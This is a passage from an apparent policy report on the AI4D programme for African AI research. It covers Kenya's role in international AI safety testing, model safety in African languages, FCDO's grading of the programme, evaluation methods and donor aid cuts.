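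The rule is probably too generous to grants like AI4D's. IDRC can hold back an instalment if a grantee misses a milestone. Any donor also regains influence when a grant comes up for renewal, and a team hoping for renewal may avoid subjects the donor dislikes. A fairer scale would account for payment terms and renewal, as well as who supplies the money.

Adan and colleagues also seem to have coded credits inconsistently. Lelapa AI, a South African company, trained and tested its InkubaLM model with free credits from Microsoft, and they rated it as having partial control over infrastructure. They rated Uhura and two other Masakhane benchmarks, AfroBench and IrokoBench, as having no control, although these also relied largely on credits. This may be because Lelapa owned the model it tested, whereas the Masakhane teams needed access to other people's models. If the three benchmarks had also been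 rated as having partial control, they would have joined Lelapa under constrained independence, leaving only the critique and the review, which ran no models, under dependent innovation.

The study has other limits, most of which Adan and colleagues acknowledge. Twelve projects with good public records are not a representative sample. Private contracts may contain terms that outsiders have not seen, and some roles may have gone unreported. The researchers reached their ratings by consensus and published no measure of how often they initially disagreed. Adan and Wiaterek also helped write the agenda that calls for an African safety institute, so the study is not an independent check on that proposal. The study's findings about who ran which test are stronger than its ratings of independence.

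### Kenya's part in the international tests

Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Government bodies from the network's ten members, including the European Union, work together on testing methods. Kenya is the only African member. The report on the first test, a pilot in November 2024, does not describe Kenya's role. In the second, in February 2025, Kenyan staff reviewed models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language.

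Kenya did more in the third test, held in July 2025, which covered AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Its staff wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and the tools to go with them, which gave other countries a way to test for crimes that matter in Kenya. Only one other institute outside the leading group contributed new tasks. Kenyan staff are also listed as co-authors of the reports on the second and third tests.

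There is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the tests. Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and wrote the scoring instructions. Four institutes contributed substantially to the design of the third test without leading it, and Kenya was the only one of them that did not also run models. Kenya could therefore influence what the network tested, but the documents do not show that it could have repeated the test alone.

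Poverty alone doesn't explain why Kenya has no documented model runs, because Canada has none either. Both countries may have agreed to specialise in languages and analysis, and dividing the work is one reason to test jointly. Interviews with participants could settle whether Kenya chose its role. Even if it did, its staff missed a chance to practise running models, the part of testing they would most need to work independently. Adan and colleagues propose that every participant lead at least one strand and get direct access to models. Joint testing would then also train people, though it might take longer.

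### Whether Kenya has a safety institute

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests AI models and advises the state on their risks. Segun and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that no African country hosted one. Fifteen months later, Adan and colleagues referred to "Kenya's AI Safety Institute". They reported that it had a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing resources of its own.

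Kenya's membership of the international network does not show that it has a safety institute, because a country could also join with an office. Kenya Daily Monitor's *Kenya Leads Africa's Participation in The International AI Safety Network Launch* (2024) describes the founding members as safety institutes and "government mandated offices". Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, represented the country at the launch, according to the Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. He told Rutkowska in an interview in *Who gets to build AI* that his own team had taken part in the network. The Kenyan member therefore seems to have grown out of his office.

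Accounts of Kenya's AI governance in 2026 describe many bodies but no safety institute. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* covers the committee that the cabinet created on 30 June, as well as the steering committee, council and secretariat proposed in a draft policy. EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would also set up an independent AI commissioner. Orembo, who sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, calls membership of the network an encouraging first step, but thinks the country still needs the technical capacity to evaluate and independently test imported models.

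Kenya most likely has a small government team that acts as its safety institute abroad. The team has the expertise to write tests and analyse results. But none of these accounts mentions a founding law, a budget or computers of its own, so Kenya does not yet have an institute that could test an advanced model by itself.

Kenya continues to make agreements on AI safety. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that Kenya was working on a declaration with countries including Britain and Australia, after talks with France about protecting children. In the same month, Kenya signed a cooperation declaration with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) notes that the company's threat report had named Kenya only days earlier. Working with a developer could give Kenyan evaluators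 access they now lack. It could also make them reluctant to publish bad results about that developer's models, unless the terms protect their right to do so.

### Safety in African languages

Weak safeguards in African languages matter to both sides of the dispute over what safety means. A patient who asks about a medicine can get a misleading answer, and someone who wants to misuse an advanced model can get help from it. Wiaterek and colleagues report that models make more false claims in African languages, and that harmful answers are easier to get in languages with little training data. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, gave dangerous advice in one African language.

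The network's second joint test provides more systematic evidence. It used more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, and human reviewers checked the scores that an AI model gave to the answers. In Kiswahili, the results of the two models tested, which came from different developers, differed by up to 31 percentage points. This suggests that scarce data is not the only cause of unsafe answers. The models sometimes added a warning to an answer and then gave part of the harmful information anyway.

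Automated scoring can hide such failures. Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so developers often use a second model as a judge. In the third joint test, the automated judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the judge. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili for most types of risk. A company that relied on the judge alone might therefore release a product in Kenya that is less safe than it believes. The problem is not specific to Africa, since the judge in the second test had the most trouble with Japanese.

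These results cover only Kiswahili, which has far more speakers and written material than most African languages. The pilot included Yoruba and found that the model performed much better in English, but the pilot measured knowledge, not safety. The two models in the second test, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, are also old by late-2026 standards. Newer models may be safer in Kiswahili, but models may be less safe in smaller languages.

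Repeating the Kiswahili test on newer models would be a good first task for a Kenyan institute or the Cape Town hub. If the 6,000 prompts were spread evenly over the ten languages, about 600 would be in Kiswahili. One reviewer could check a model's answers in about 20 hours, at two minutes each.

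## How results are measured, and what older research consortia achieved

FCDO gave AI4D's second phase an A+ in its first annual review, in April 2025. The grade means the programme delivered moderately more than its managers had planned for the year. It does not measure whether African institutions now do better research, and most of AI4D's laboratories are too new for anyone to know. Older programmes in genomics and health have a longer record. Researchers would have to follow applicants who narrowly missed getting a grant to find out what the grants themselves changed.

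### How FCDO calculates a grade

FCDO took over its scoring system from its predecessor, the Department for International Development (DFID). Staff give each of a programme's outputs an impact weight, and the weights add up to 100 per cent. At the annual review, they compare each output with that year's milestones and grade it from A++ ("substantially exceeded expectation") down to C.

DFID's *Portfolio Quality Index (PQI)* converts the grades into points: 150 for A++, 125 for A+, 100 for A, 75 for B and 50 for C. The programme's score is then a weighted average:

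score = sum of (impact weight × points for each output)

A score between 112.6 and 137.5 gives an overall grade of A+, and anything higher gives an A++. The table applies DFID's points to the weights and grades in FCDO's review of AI4D.

| Output | Weight | Grade | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing research to policymakers | 23% | A++ | 34.50 |
| Evidence on AI governance and AI's effects | 23% | A+ | 28.75 |
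| Datasets | 13% | A+ | 16.25 |
| Laboratories and networks | 23% | A+ | 28.75 |
| AI applications | 18% | A+ | 22.50 |
| Expansion of proven applications | 0% | None | 0 |
| Total | 100% | A+ | 130.75 |

The points date from DFID's time, so FCDO may have changed them since, but they produce the grade that FCDO awarded. The last output had no weight because FCDO did not expect to expand any application in the first year.

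A score of 130.75 is high by the standards of British aid. DFID's *Portfolio Quality Index* for 2018–19 gives an average of 103.8 across all its programmes, and the research division averaged 104.7 in 2016. The Center for Global Development's *Survival of the Fittest or Missing at Random?*, an analysis of 1,458 British aid programmes, found that programmes graded below an A accounted for only 6 per cent of the 2021/22 budget, and that just one small programme had a C.

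Averaging can also hide a serious failure. In DFID's worked example, an output that makes up 30 per cent of a project gets a C, yet the project scores 90 and receives an A.

The grade depends as much on the milestones as on the work. If AI4D's managers had predicted the year's results exactly, every output would have "met expectation", and the same papers, students and datasets would have earned 100 points and an A. The Center for Global Development likewise points out that, across the whole system, an A reflects how a programme did against its own plan, not against what other programmes could achieve for the money.

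DFID adopted this approach deliberately. Until 2012, reviewers estimated how likely each project was to reach its goals, and they judged only 15 per cent likely to reach them fully. DFID's *Reviewing and Scoring Projects* (2011) concluded that either projects were doing badly or staff were setting targets too high. It told staff to choose results they expected to achieve and then measure what happened. This made the reviews more factual, but it also gave managers a reason to set cautious targets.

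### What the A+ rests on

AI4D has 23 output indicators, and 13 of them had a milestone in the first year. All 13 are counts. Ten record what the programme or its grantees did, such as holding events, publishing papers and supporting students. The other three record outsiders downloading datasets, asking African institutions for their expertise, and adopting policies that drew on AI4D's evidence.

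Two of those three, the requests for expertise and the new policies, counted towards the score only because FCDO and IDRC had moved them from outcomes to outputs. Annual reviews do not grade outcomes. The move probably did not affect the A++ for policy work, because three of the other four indicators for that output had also "substantially exceeded" their milestones.

FCDO had no consistent rule for what counted as "substantially". The table shows how far some results exceeded their milestones and the label FCDO gave each one.

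| Indicator | Above the milestone by | FCDO's label |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories and networks | 12% | Moderately exceeded |
| Health applications | 21% | Substantially exceeded |
| Dataset downloads | 28% | Moderately exceeded |
| Publications for policymakers | 44% | Substantially exceeded |
| Postgraduates supported | 90% | Substantially exceeded |
| New datasets | 100% | Moderately exceeded |

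The reviewers graded two outputs, evidence and applications, more strictly than DFID's definitions required. Each output had one indicator with a milestone, and in both cases FCDO judged that the result had substantially exceeded it. FCDO gave both outputs an A+, although by the definitions they should have received an A++, which would have raised the programme's score to 141 and its overall grade to A++. For the evidence output, FCDO pointed out that the other two indicators had no milestones that year. It did not explain why the applications output fell short of an A++, but four of that output's five indicators had no milestone either, so the reviewers may have been reluctant to award the top grade based on a single indicator.

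The grade for the evidence output, which makes up 23 per cent of the overall score, has the weakest basis. The output's title refers to "high-quality" evidence on governing AI and on AI's social and economic effects, but FCDO graded it only on the number of working papers and conference papers, and nobody had assessed their quality. Grantees also published two peer-reviewed articles, one on AI in African farming and one on health care in South Asia. That is a reasonable number for a first year, since journals are slow, but neither FCDO nor IDRC yet had a way to measure the research's quality.

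Several results match their milestones exactly, including the engagements with senior policymakers and the training in gender and disability inclusion. Two outcome figures also match: the 1,100 people the applications reached and the £950,000 in additional funding that supported teams raised. However, FCDO states elsewhere in the review that it set no outcome milestones for the first year and only recorded starting values, so it most likely entered the starting value as both the milestone and the result. These two figures can serve as a baseline for later years, but they are not evidence of success in the first year.

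The count of 28 laboratories and networks is also hard to reproduce. FCDO's explanation lists 12 laboratories, three networks on farming, gender and maternal health, and what it treats as seven health networks, for a total of 22. Two of the laboratories had not opened. The missing six may include the policy hubs and other centres. Without those six, AI4D would have fallen short of its milestone of 25.

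FCDO reports that choosing partners and methods for work on education, climate change and disability took longer than it had expected. These delays did not lower the programme's grade, because none of these subjects had a milestone that year. The A+ therefore covers only the parts of the programme that were ready to be graded. A manager could defend this, because it makes little sense to grade work that has hardly begun.

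Milestones can also be low because a field is new and nobody knows what to expect. AI4D's milestone for all its datasets was 400 downloads. IDRC's *Annual Report 2023-2024* mentions that users had downloaded KenCorpus, a collection of Kenyan text and speech from the Lacuna Fund, 250,000 times. Automated software may account for many of those downloads, but AI4D's target was so far below the count for another IDRC-backed project that reaching it would be weak evidence of success.

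FCDO recommended more realistic milestones for later years. In its current rules, FCDO (2026) accepts that a well-managed programme that misses its targets but learns from its mistakes can be worth more than one that exceeds modest targets. If AI4D follows the recommendation, its grade could fall even as its work improves, so comparing the results themselves will be more useful in later reviews than comparing letter grades.

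### Who does the grading

FCDO's programme lead and programme manager led the review of AI4D, and the head of their team's portfolio checked it. These officials know the programme well, but a poor grade would reflect on their own work. In 2019, DFID described output scores as "subjective and self-reported" and warned that the average could rise because staff were scoring more generously.

Grades also affect budgets. When Britain began to cut aid in 2021, programmes graded below A at first lost a larger share of their money than those graded above it, according to the Center for Global Development. Under FCDO's rules, repeated Bs lead to a formal improvement plan and possibly to closure. Staff who believe in a programme therefore have reason to avoid a B, and the easiest way to do that is to choose milestones the programme will almost certainly reach.

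The 2026 rules require that each review be approved by someone who took no part in it. They also suggest hiring outside monitors to check what partners report. A monitor could visit a sample of AI4D's laboratories, count the students and ask them what support they had received. This would cost little and would settle several uncertainties in the first review.

FCDO's rules now list five tests of value for money. The 2025 review covered four of them: the price of inputs, the efficiency of delivery, the link from outputs to outcomes, and fairness. It omitted the fifth, cost-effectiveness, which compares a programme's overall effect with its cost. Nobody could have calculated that after one year. But some of FCDO's evidence for efficiency, such as the 34 grants that IDRC had issued, shows only that the programme was spending money.

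FCDO reviews its programmes every year, so AI4D's second review was due around April 2026, or July if a director approved the one three-month delay the rules allow. That September, Vota (2026) reported in *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide* that the latest published review had given AI4D an A+. Vota did not date the review and may have meant the one from 2025, so the article does not show that AI4D earned the same grade twice.

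Under DFID's system, reviewers discuss a programme's outcomes each year but grade them only when it ends. AI4D is due to finish on 31 March 2029, and FCDO's rules allow three months for the final review. Unless the timetable changes, the donors will have spent the money before reviewers first grade whether AI4D improved policies and spread useful applications. That grade is due by the end of June 2029.

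### IDRC's test of research quality

IDRC developed Research Quality Plus (RQ+), a method for evaluating research, because the usual measures are poorly suited to development research. Journal citations, for example, favour subjects that interest researchers in rich countries. A study that helps Ghana's agriculture ministry control a crop disease may attract few citations and still be excellent.

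Under RQ+, expert reviewers rate research on four aspects, each on a scale from 1 to 8:

- integrity: whether the methods are sound and support the conclusions;
- legitimacy: whether the researchers treated participants fairly and took account of gender and local knowledge;
- importance: whether the work is original and addresses a problem that matters;
- positioning for use: whether the people who need the findings can get them in time and act on them.

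The reviewers also consider the conditions in which the team worked, such as how established the field was and whether good data existed. They are supposed to base their ratings on evidence beyond the paper itself, which can include interviews with people who use the research.

This suits AI4D, which wants sound research that also influences policy. But AI4D's indicator reduces the ratings to one number, which can hide weak methods. Suppose one paper gets 6 for all four aspects and another gets 3 for integrity and 7 for the others. Both average 6, but the second has weak methods and is well placed to influence policy. AI4D could avoid the problem by publishing the four ratings separately and setting a minimum for integrity.

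AI4D had no RQ+ scores in its first year because most of the research appeared late in the period. FCDO expected an average score in the next review, and expected scores for research on how to expand AI applications from 2026–27. IDRC was also looking into assessing papers when grantees submit them. That would make it easier to cover every paper, but it would undermine the method if busy staff rated papers from their abstracts. Since IDRC chose and funded the research, outside reviewers would make the scores more convincing.

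### The evaluation of phase one

Monitoring checks whether a programme delivered what it planned. DFID defines an evaluation as an independent assessment of what a programme did, what happened as a result and why. According to FCDO, IDRC commissioned Genesis Analytics in early 2024 to carry out such an evaluation of AI4D's first phase.

IDRC had advertised for evaluators a year earlier. The tender, IDRC's *AI4D Africa Mid-Term Evaluation* (2023), planned for work between March and August 2023. Genesis may have won that contract and started late, or IDRC may have commissioned a second study. In either case, the tender shows what IDRC wanted to know. It proposed to ask:

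- how well the laboratories, scholarships and innovation networks developed people's skills;
- whether the innovation networks were producing AI applications that answered a clear need;
- whether grantees were influencing policy;
- whether the programme strengthened women's leadership and reflected Africa's languages;
- how well IDRC was responding to grantees and to changes in the field.

Most of these questions were about how well AI4D was "positioned" to do something. That was sensible for a programme about halfway through, but a programme can be well positioned to train researchers without having trained many. The evaluators were to collect their own data and would also see IDRC's proposal and annual reports to Sida, the executive committee's decisions and the programme's monitoring records. The tender called for independent evaluators and for anonymised data that the public could request.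 It did not call for a comparison with institutions or people that AI4D had turned down.

According to FCDO's summary, Genesis described AI4D as an early investor in African AI and a champion of its ethical use, and highlighted the programme's commitment to gender equality and inclusion. FCDO reports no figures from the evaluation, such as the number of interviews, the share of students who finished their degrees or an estimate of what grantees would have done without the money. Readers therefore cannot judge from the summary how strong Genesis's evidence was.

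Genesis found that AI4D could do more to connect its grantees with one another, with companies and with government. Genesis also called for training and applications that responded more closely to what employers and users needed, better sharing of knowledge within the programme, and clearer communication of the programme's effects.

IDRC acted on several of these points. It paid for coordination among the policy hubs and among the laboratories, and set up the mentoring scheme at ACTS. It also redesigned the innovation networks so that they would both support new products and study how AI works in fields such as farming. This last change may be the most important for a programme that aims to build research capacity, because a team can build a working app without learning how to find out whether it helps anyone.

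The evaluation came too late to inform the main decision, which was whether to continue funding. The 2023 tender put this question first among the evaluation's purposes, but Britain and Canada announced the second phase in November 2023, before the date that FCDO gives for Genesis's work. Genesis could still influence how the donors spent the money.

The evaluation's independence is also open to question. Genesis had written the study behind the USD 2.9 trillion forecast for AI4D, and later wrote a research agenda and a policy brief for the programme. Genesis did criticise its regular client in the evaluation, but the next one would be more credible if a firm or university with no other work for AI4D wrote it and the donors published it in full.

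It could also clarify what happened to the first phase's innovation networks. IDRC's tender described five, on agriculture, climate, education, gender, and sexual and maternal health, but IDRC reported four in its annual report a year later. The donors could learn as much from a network that failed or merged with another as from one that succeeded.

### Genomics, health and the science councils

Some African research programmes have run long enough to give an idea of what lasts. Human Heredity and Health in Africa (H3Africa) studied how genes affect disease in African populations. The US National Institutes of Health and the British foundation Wellcome spent well over USD 100 million on it between 2012 and 2022. African scientists led the projects, and the programme's rules gave them time to publish before outsiders could use their data.

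H3Africa produced research that scientists elsewhere needed. In 2020, its members published an analysis of the genomes of 426 people from 50 ethnic and language groups, describing more than three million genetic variants for the first time. The consortium also built shared facilities, including stores for biological samples and a bioinformatics network, H3ABioNet, led from the University of Cape Town. In 2016, the network taught an introductory course to 364 people at 20 institutions in ten countries, using online lectures and local classrooms. AI courses that run on several campuses at once follow much the same model.

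Part of what H3Africa built outlasted its grants because the US National Institutes of Health funded a successor. In 2021, the agency announced about USD 75 million over five years for data science in African health research. Nicola Mulder, who led H3ABioNet, went on to lead the new programme's data platform in Cape Town. A team that can win another large grant has clearly gained research capacity, but the new funding postponed the harder test of whether the team could continue without any foreign grant.

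DELTAS Africa, which began in 2015, focused on training health researchers, from master's students to senior scientists. Wellcome and DFID provided about USD 100 million over five years for 11 programmes, each led by an African institution with partners in other countries. The programmes also paid for better research management. One, led by the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, trained biostatisticians, whose skills overlap with those of AI researchers.

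While DELTAS Africa was running, researchers at the Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine also worked with it to study how trainees and institutions developed. Such research can explain why a fellowship helped one person and not another, but it cannot show how many trainees would have succeeded without one, because ambitious researchers with good supervisors are more likely to win fellowships. A second round followed in 2023, with about USD 70 million for 14 consortia. The research groups outlasted the first round's funding arrangements, which the African Academy of Sciences managed from Nairobi. A new body, the Science for Africa Foundation, manages the second round.

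The Science Granting Councils Initiative also began in 2015, but it trains the public bodies that fund research instead of the researchers. It has helped national councils run competitions, keep better records and fund projects jointly. The best result would be councils that give out more of their own governments' money and choose better projects. An evaluator could test this by comparing each council before and after it joined on its domestic budget, the time it takes to pay a grant and the quality of the projects it selects. The number of participating councils has grown to 20, which shows that governments find the initiative worth joining. Foreign funding has continued into a third phase, so nobody has yet seen which improvements would last without it.

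Reviews of smaller programmes often rely on the grantees' own accounts. *Digital Innovation for Development in Africa (DIDA) programme*, a review by Britain's national research funder, UKRI, covered a field close to AI4D's. It drew its data and examples from grant holders' reports and funding announcements. UKRI called the review "light-touch". This is a cheap way to learn what happened in each project, but grant holders have little reason to report that they would have managed without the grant.

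The results from health research apply only partly to AI. The older programmes' long-term funding, African leadership and shared facilities seem to suit both fields. H3Africa ran for ten years, so a student could finish a doctorate and then lead a project within the same programme. AI4D's two phases will together last about nine years, but a laboratory that joined in 2024 will have had only five years by the end.

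African genetic data also gave H3Africa's scientists a strong position, because nobody can study African populations without African participants. Speech in African languages gives AI researchers a similar advantage, but general methods for training models do not, because people anywhere can develop them. A genome sequence stays useful for decades, whereas an AI laboratory has to replace its processors every few years and retest its results on new models.

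Health and AI researchers also have different job options. Hospitals, ministries and long-established research institutes employ health researchers in Africa. An AI graduate can more easily take a remote job with a foreign company, so a scholarship that kept epidemiologists in research may work less well for machine learning specialists. The record of the health consortia is therefore most relevant to AI4D's own health projects, such as its epidemic preparedness network, which had 16 hubs in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East by 2024, according to IDRC. That record is a weaker guide to research on AI governance or on testing advanced models.

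### Comparing winners with near misses

Counting successful graduates does not show how many succeeded because of the programme, since stronger applicants are more likely to win grants and would have outperformed weaker ones even without funding. An evaluator can estimate the grant's effect with a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants who scored just above the funding cutoff with those who scored just below it. If the cutoff is 70 marks, applicants with 71 are probably much like those with 69, so a large difference between the two groups' later careers is likely to come from the grant.

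The numbers in this example are invented. A scholarship scheme marks applicants out of 100 and funds everyone who scores at least 70. Five years later, an evaluator finds out which applicants are still doing AI research in Africa.

| Group | Funded | Not funded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 65% | 25% | 40 points |
| Applicants within three marks of the line | 60% (12 of 20) | 40% (8 of 20) | 20 points |

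The second row is the fairer estimate, because the first also includes very strong winners and very weak losers, which makes the scheme look twice as effective. The second row suggests that 4 of the 20 funded people near the line are in African research because of the scholarship, and that another 8 would have been there anyway.

This also changes the cost per researcher. If each of the 20 scholarships cost £20,000, the total is £400,000. That is about £33,000 for each of the 12 people who stayed, but £100,000 for each of the 4 extra researchers. A donor who wants to know what its money bought needs the second figure.

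Groups of 20 are too small for a firm answer. The uncertainty in the difference between two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, in groups of size *n*₁ and *n*₂ is roughly:

standard error = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

The standard error here is about 15 points, so the true effect could plausibly lie between −10 and +50 points. With 200 people in each group, the range would narrow to 10–30 points, and the evaluator could be fairly confident that the scholarships had helped.

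No single AI4D scheme is large enough for this. ACTS, for example, supported 27 doctoral students in the whole first phase. But donors could combine several years of applications to AI4D, the Masakhane hub and the science councils, as long as each kept its applicants' scores and asked permission to contact them later. IDRC already scores concept notes out of 100. It would also have to record when a committee departed from the ranking, for instance to include more women or French speakers, because in those cases the scores alone would not determine who was funded.

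Some applicants who narrowly miss a scholarship will win a different one, and others may join a laboratory that AI4D funds. In both cases, comparing them with applicants who narrowly won would make the original grant look less useful than it was. The result also applies only to applicants near the cutoff, so it would not show how much a scholarship helps an outstanding student, or one who could not have applied without more support.

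A lottery would give a clearer answer. If 60 applicants were good enough for 30 places, the organisers could draw names and follow both those who got a place and those who didn't. A draw is arguably no less fair than a ranking when reviewers cannot reliably tell the 30th applicant from the 31st, though some people would find it unfair.

Neither method works well for laboratories, because there are only about a dozen and each is different. The universities that applied for AI4D's first laboratories in 2021 and lost would still make a useful comparison. An evaluator could track winning and losing universities from several years before the competition, counting each one's doctoral graduates in AI, papers with a first author at the university, and grants that the university leads. If the winners had already been growing faster, the evaluator could not credit the laboratories with all of their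 later growth.

Evaluators would learn the most about either group two or three years after the grant ends, when they could see whether the university still employs the lecturers, admits doctoral students and keeps the machines running.

### What the AI Evidence Alliance will test

AI4D already funds rigorous evaluation of AI products, but not of research capacity. Its AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, led by the research centre J-PAL and the evaluation organisation IDinsight, has a budget of £2.75 million (J-PAL, 2025). The alliance is part of a USD 7.5 million collaboration with Google.org and will fund studies in Africa and Asia. J-PAL is best known for randomised trials, in which researchers choose at random who gets a service first and then compare the groups.

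Jacaranda Health, a non-profit organisation, receives about 1.1 million text messages a month through a service for pregnant women in Kenya. It worked with researchers on an AI system that picks out the urgent messages. IDRC reports that, in one comparison, the version of the service with this system was 17 per cent better at spotting high-risk conditions and cut the helpdesk's workload by 12 per cent. A trial could also test whether women with dangerous symptoms reached a hospital sooner and whether fewer of them died.

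Such a trial would help a health ministry decide whether to buy the system. It would show little about whether AI4D's grants had made Kenyan researchers better able to develop the next one, since a foreign company could have built an equally effective tool, and a team can learn a great deal from building one that fails. The UK government says AI4D's evaluation partnership is meant to guide responsible innovation and reduce bias and exclusion, aims that also concern the products.

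The alliance could still build some research capacity along the way. J-PAL says it will support locally led research, and an African economist who runs a large trial gains experience that few AI laboratories offer. AI4D could also ask J-PAL to help design the next scholarship competition so that unsuccessful applicants can be tracked. It would need to do this before the competition opens, because nobody can reconstruct missing marks or ask permission from applicants whose details have been deleted.

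## What happens when donors cut or end funding

AI4D's second phase ends in March 2029, and the governments that have funded it, Britain, Canada and Sweden, are all cutting aid. A university can plan for a grant's scheduled end, but a cut halfway through does more damage because the university has already admitted students, hired staff and bought machines.

### What a grant leaves exposed

Students are the most exposed when funding ends. Someone who began a four-year doctorate in September 2026 would finish 18 months after AI4D's present funding runs out. AI4D's doctoral scholarships pay up to USD 28,000. If that covers three years, a fourth year would cost about USD 9,300 per student, or about USD 75,000 for the eight doctoral candidates the Ghanaian laboratory had in early 2025.

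When a grant ends, lecturers at a public university keep their government salaries, but research assistants, accountants and grant managers often have contracts that end with it. The founding grants of CAD 1 million over three years suggest that a whole laboratory costs roughly CAD 330,000 a year, so twelve would need CAD 4 million a year, or about £2.2 million. That is less than a fifth of what FCDO would have to spend each year to use its full AI4D budget by 2029, so donors could keep the laboratories open for much less than the programme costs now.

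Machines need power, repairs and eventually replacement. A university that buys USD 300,000 of equipment with a five-year life has to save USD 60,000 a year to replace it. One large server drawing 10 kilowatts around the clock uses 87,600 kilowatt-hours a year. At an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about USD 13,000, not counting cooling and technicians.

The main expense in maintaining a speech dataset is paying someone to correct errors, answer users and deal with speakers who withdraw their consent. Without that person, the files stay online but slowly become less reliable. The 1,846 hours of transcribed speech in Google's WAXAL dataset would take up about 210 gigabytes at a sound quality common in speech research, which costs only a few dollars a month to store online.

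Policy advice may be the hardest activity to sustain. Two of AI4D's three policy hubs are not part of a university, so their researchers have no lecturer's salary to fall back on. A ministry that has received free advice for years probably has no budget to buy it. If the ministry starts paying, the adviser has more reason to avoid criticising it. If nobody pays, the ministry may turn to a technology company that offers free help.

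### USAID's exit and the British cuts

The American aid agency USAID was the first partner to leave AI4D. It had agreed to help fund the programme's work on computing power before the US government restructured the agency in 2025. In its review that April, FCDO still cited USAID's money as evidence that the programme was good value. FCDO also reported that IDRC and Canada's foreign ministry were discussing more money for computing. Ten months after the review, Britain and Canada announced the computing hub in Cape Town, so the work survived, though possibly on a smaller scale than the partners first planned.

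Britain's cuts are larger and will take several years. In February 2025, the government decided to reduce aid from 0.5 per cent of national income to 0.3 per cent by 2027 and spend the money on defence. *UK aid spending to 2029*, by Britain's independent aid watchdog, ICAI, puts the fall at 42 per cent, from £15.3 billion in 2023 to a planned £8.8 billion in 2027–28. Excluding the part that will support refugees inside Britain, aid will be only 0.237 per cent of national income.

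FCDO (2026) estimated how much it would cut different kinds of spending. The table compares its plans for the three years from April 2026 with 2025/26.

| FCDO aid spending | Planned reduction |
|---|---|
| Contributions to multilateral organisations | 22% |
| All programme spending | 31% |
| Country and regional programmes | 36% |
| Programmes managed from headquarters | 42% |
| Research and development | 44% |

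Research loses more than most other spending, with a cut of 60 per cent from its 2024/25 level. The type of support is also changing. Ministers promise to provide "expertise rather than grants" in FCDO's *Official Development Assistance (ODA) programme allocations 2026/27* (2026). Visiting British specialists can help design a laboratory, but students who lose scholarships would still need funding.

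Country budgets matter too, because British officials in Africa sometimes add to AI4D's funding, as they have for the laboratory in Ghana. Civil Service World's *FCDO sets out detail on overseas aid cuts* reports that country and regional aid to Africa was £1.5 billion in 2024–25 and will fall to £677 million in 2028–29. According to ICAI, Kenya, Tanzania and Rwanda, which all have AI4D laboratories, will each receive £5 million a year by then, and South Africa will receive nothing. These cuts do not directly affect AI4D, which FCDO manages from headquarters, but they make it harder for its grantees to find other British funding.

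### AI4D's £53 million

FCDO has not published how much of its £53 million for AI4D remains after the cuts. The March 2026 allocations set budgets for whole directorates, and FCDO said it had not yet decided on most individual programmes. *New FCDO Annual Report lays bare devastating cuts*, by Bond, the network of British aid charities, notes that the department's next annual report also gave no breakdown within directorates.

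Vota found only one line for digital development in FCDO's tables, an allocation of £70 million to the Global Tech directorate over the three years (£24 million, £22 million and £24 million). He could not tell whether AI4D belongs to this directorate or to FCDO's research portfolio.

FCDO had paid out £6.46 million on AI4D by April 2025. If it spread the rest evenly over the following four years, about £35 million would fall in the period the new allocations cover. AI4D would then take up half of Global Tech's budget, which is possible but would leave little for anything else.

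As an illustration, if AI4D is in the research portfolio and loses the same 44 per cent as research overall, its yearly British funding would drop from £11.6 million to £6.5 million. FCDO would then have paid about £38 million by March 2029, £15 million less than it approved. The actual figures could differ because the cut may not fall equally on every programme.

AI4D would also fit poorly in the research portfolio, which FCDO wants to focus mainly on fragile and conflict-affected places in Africa and in South and West Asia. In April 2025, Britain was funding laboratories in nine African countries, of which only Ethiopia and Nigeria are on the list of fragile states that FCDO uses. The laboratories in those two countries had not yet opened. Burkina Faso and Mali are also on the list, but Canada alone pays for their laboratories.

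Several signs suggest that the programme is continuing. FCDO's public record listed it as active in January 2026. LIRNEasia's *AI4D Archives* describes a three-year AI4D project on policy in Asia that began in February 2026, a year after Britain announced the aid cut but before FCDO set its allocations. In May, IDRC still described AI4D as a programme of more than CAD 100 million with 13 laboratories, though an agency may leave an old total on its website after a budget changes.

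Britain is also starting new AI programmes. FCDO's *AI for Development Science Breakthroughs* describes "small, targeted catalytic funding" for three to five projects on subjects such as weather prediction and drug discovery. FCDO's *Launching AI for development science breakthroughs* places this programme in the research portfolio, so Global Tech's £70 million is not all of Britain's AI aid. A separate programme covers AI in Ethiopia. No total has been published, so nobody outside FCDO can tell whether the new programmes add to AI4D's money or replace some of it.

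Setting budgets for three years at a time should make planning easier. ICAI, the aid watchdog, considers this long overdue, because sudden changes since 2021 have made British aid less effective. AI4D's grantees will benefit only when FCDO tells them how much they will receive, and ministers can still revise the plans. Outside scrutiny is also shrinking, as the *Annual report 2025-26* records a 40 per cent cut to ICAI's programme budget from April 2026.

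### IDRC and Sida

Canada's government cut IDRC's budget a week after Randeep Sarai, the secretary of state for international development, told a parliamentary committee on 28 October 2025 that IDRC was one of Canada's best investments. According to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa cutting foreign aid and research spending back to pre-pandemic level* (2025), IDRC will lose CAD 11.4 million in the year from April 2026, and the yearly cut will grow to CAD 23.5 million by the end of five years. These cuts equal about 7 per cent and 15 per cent of the CAD 159.4 million that Parliament gave IDRC for 2025–26.

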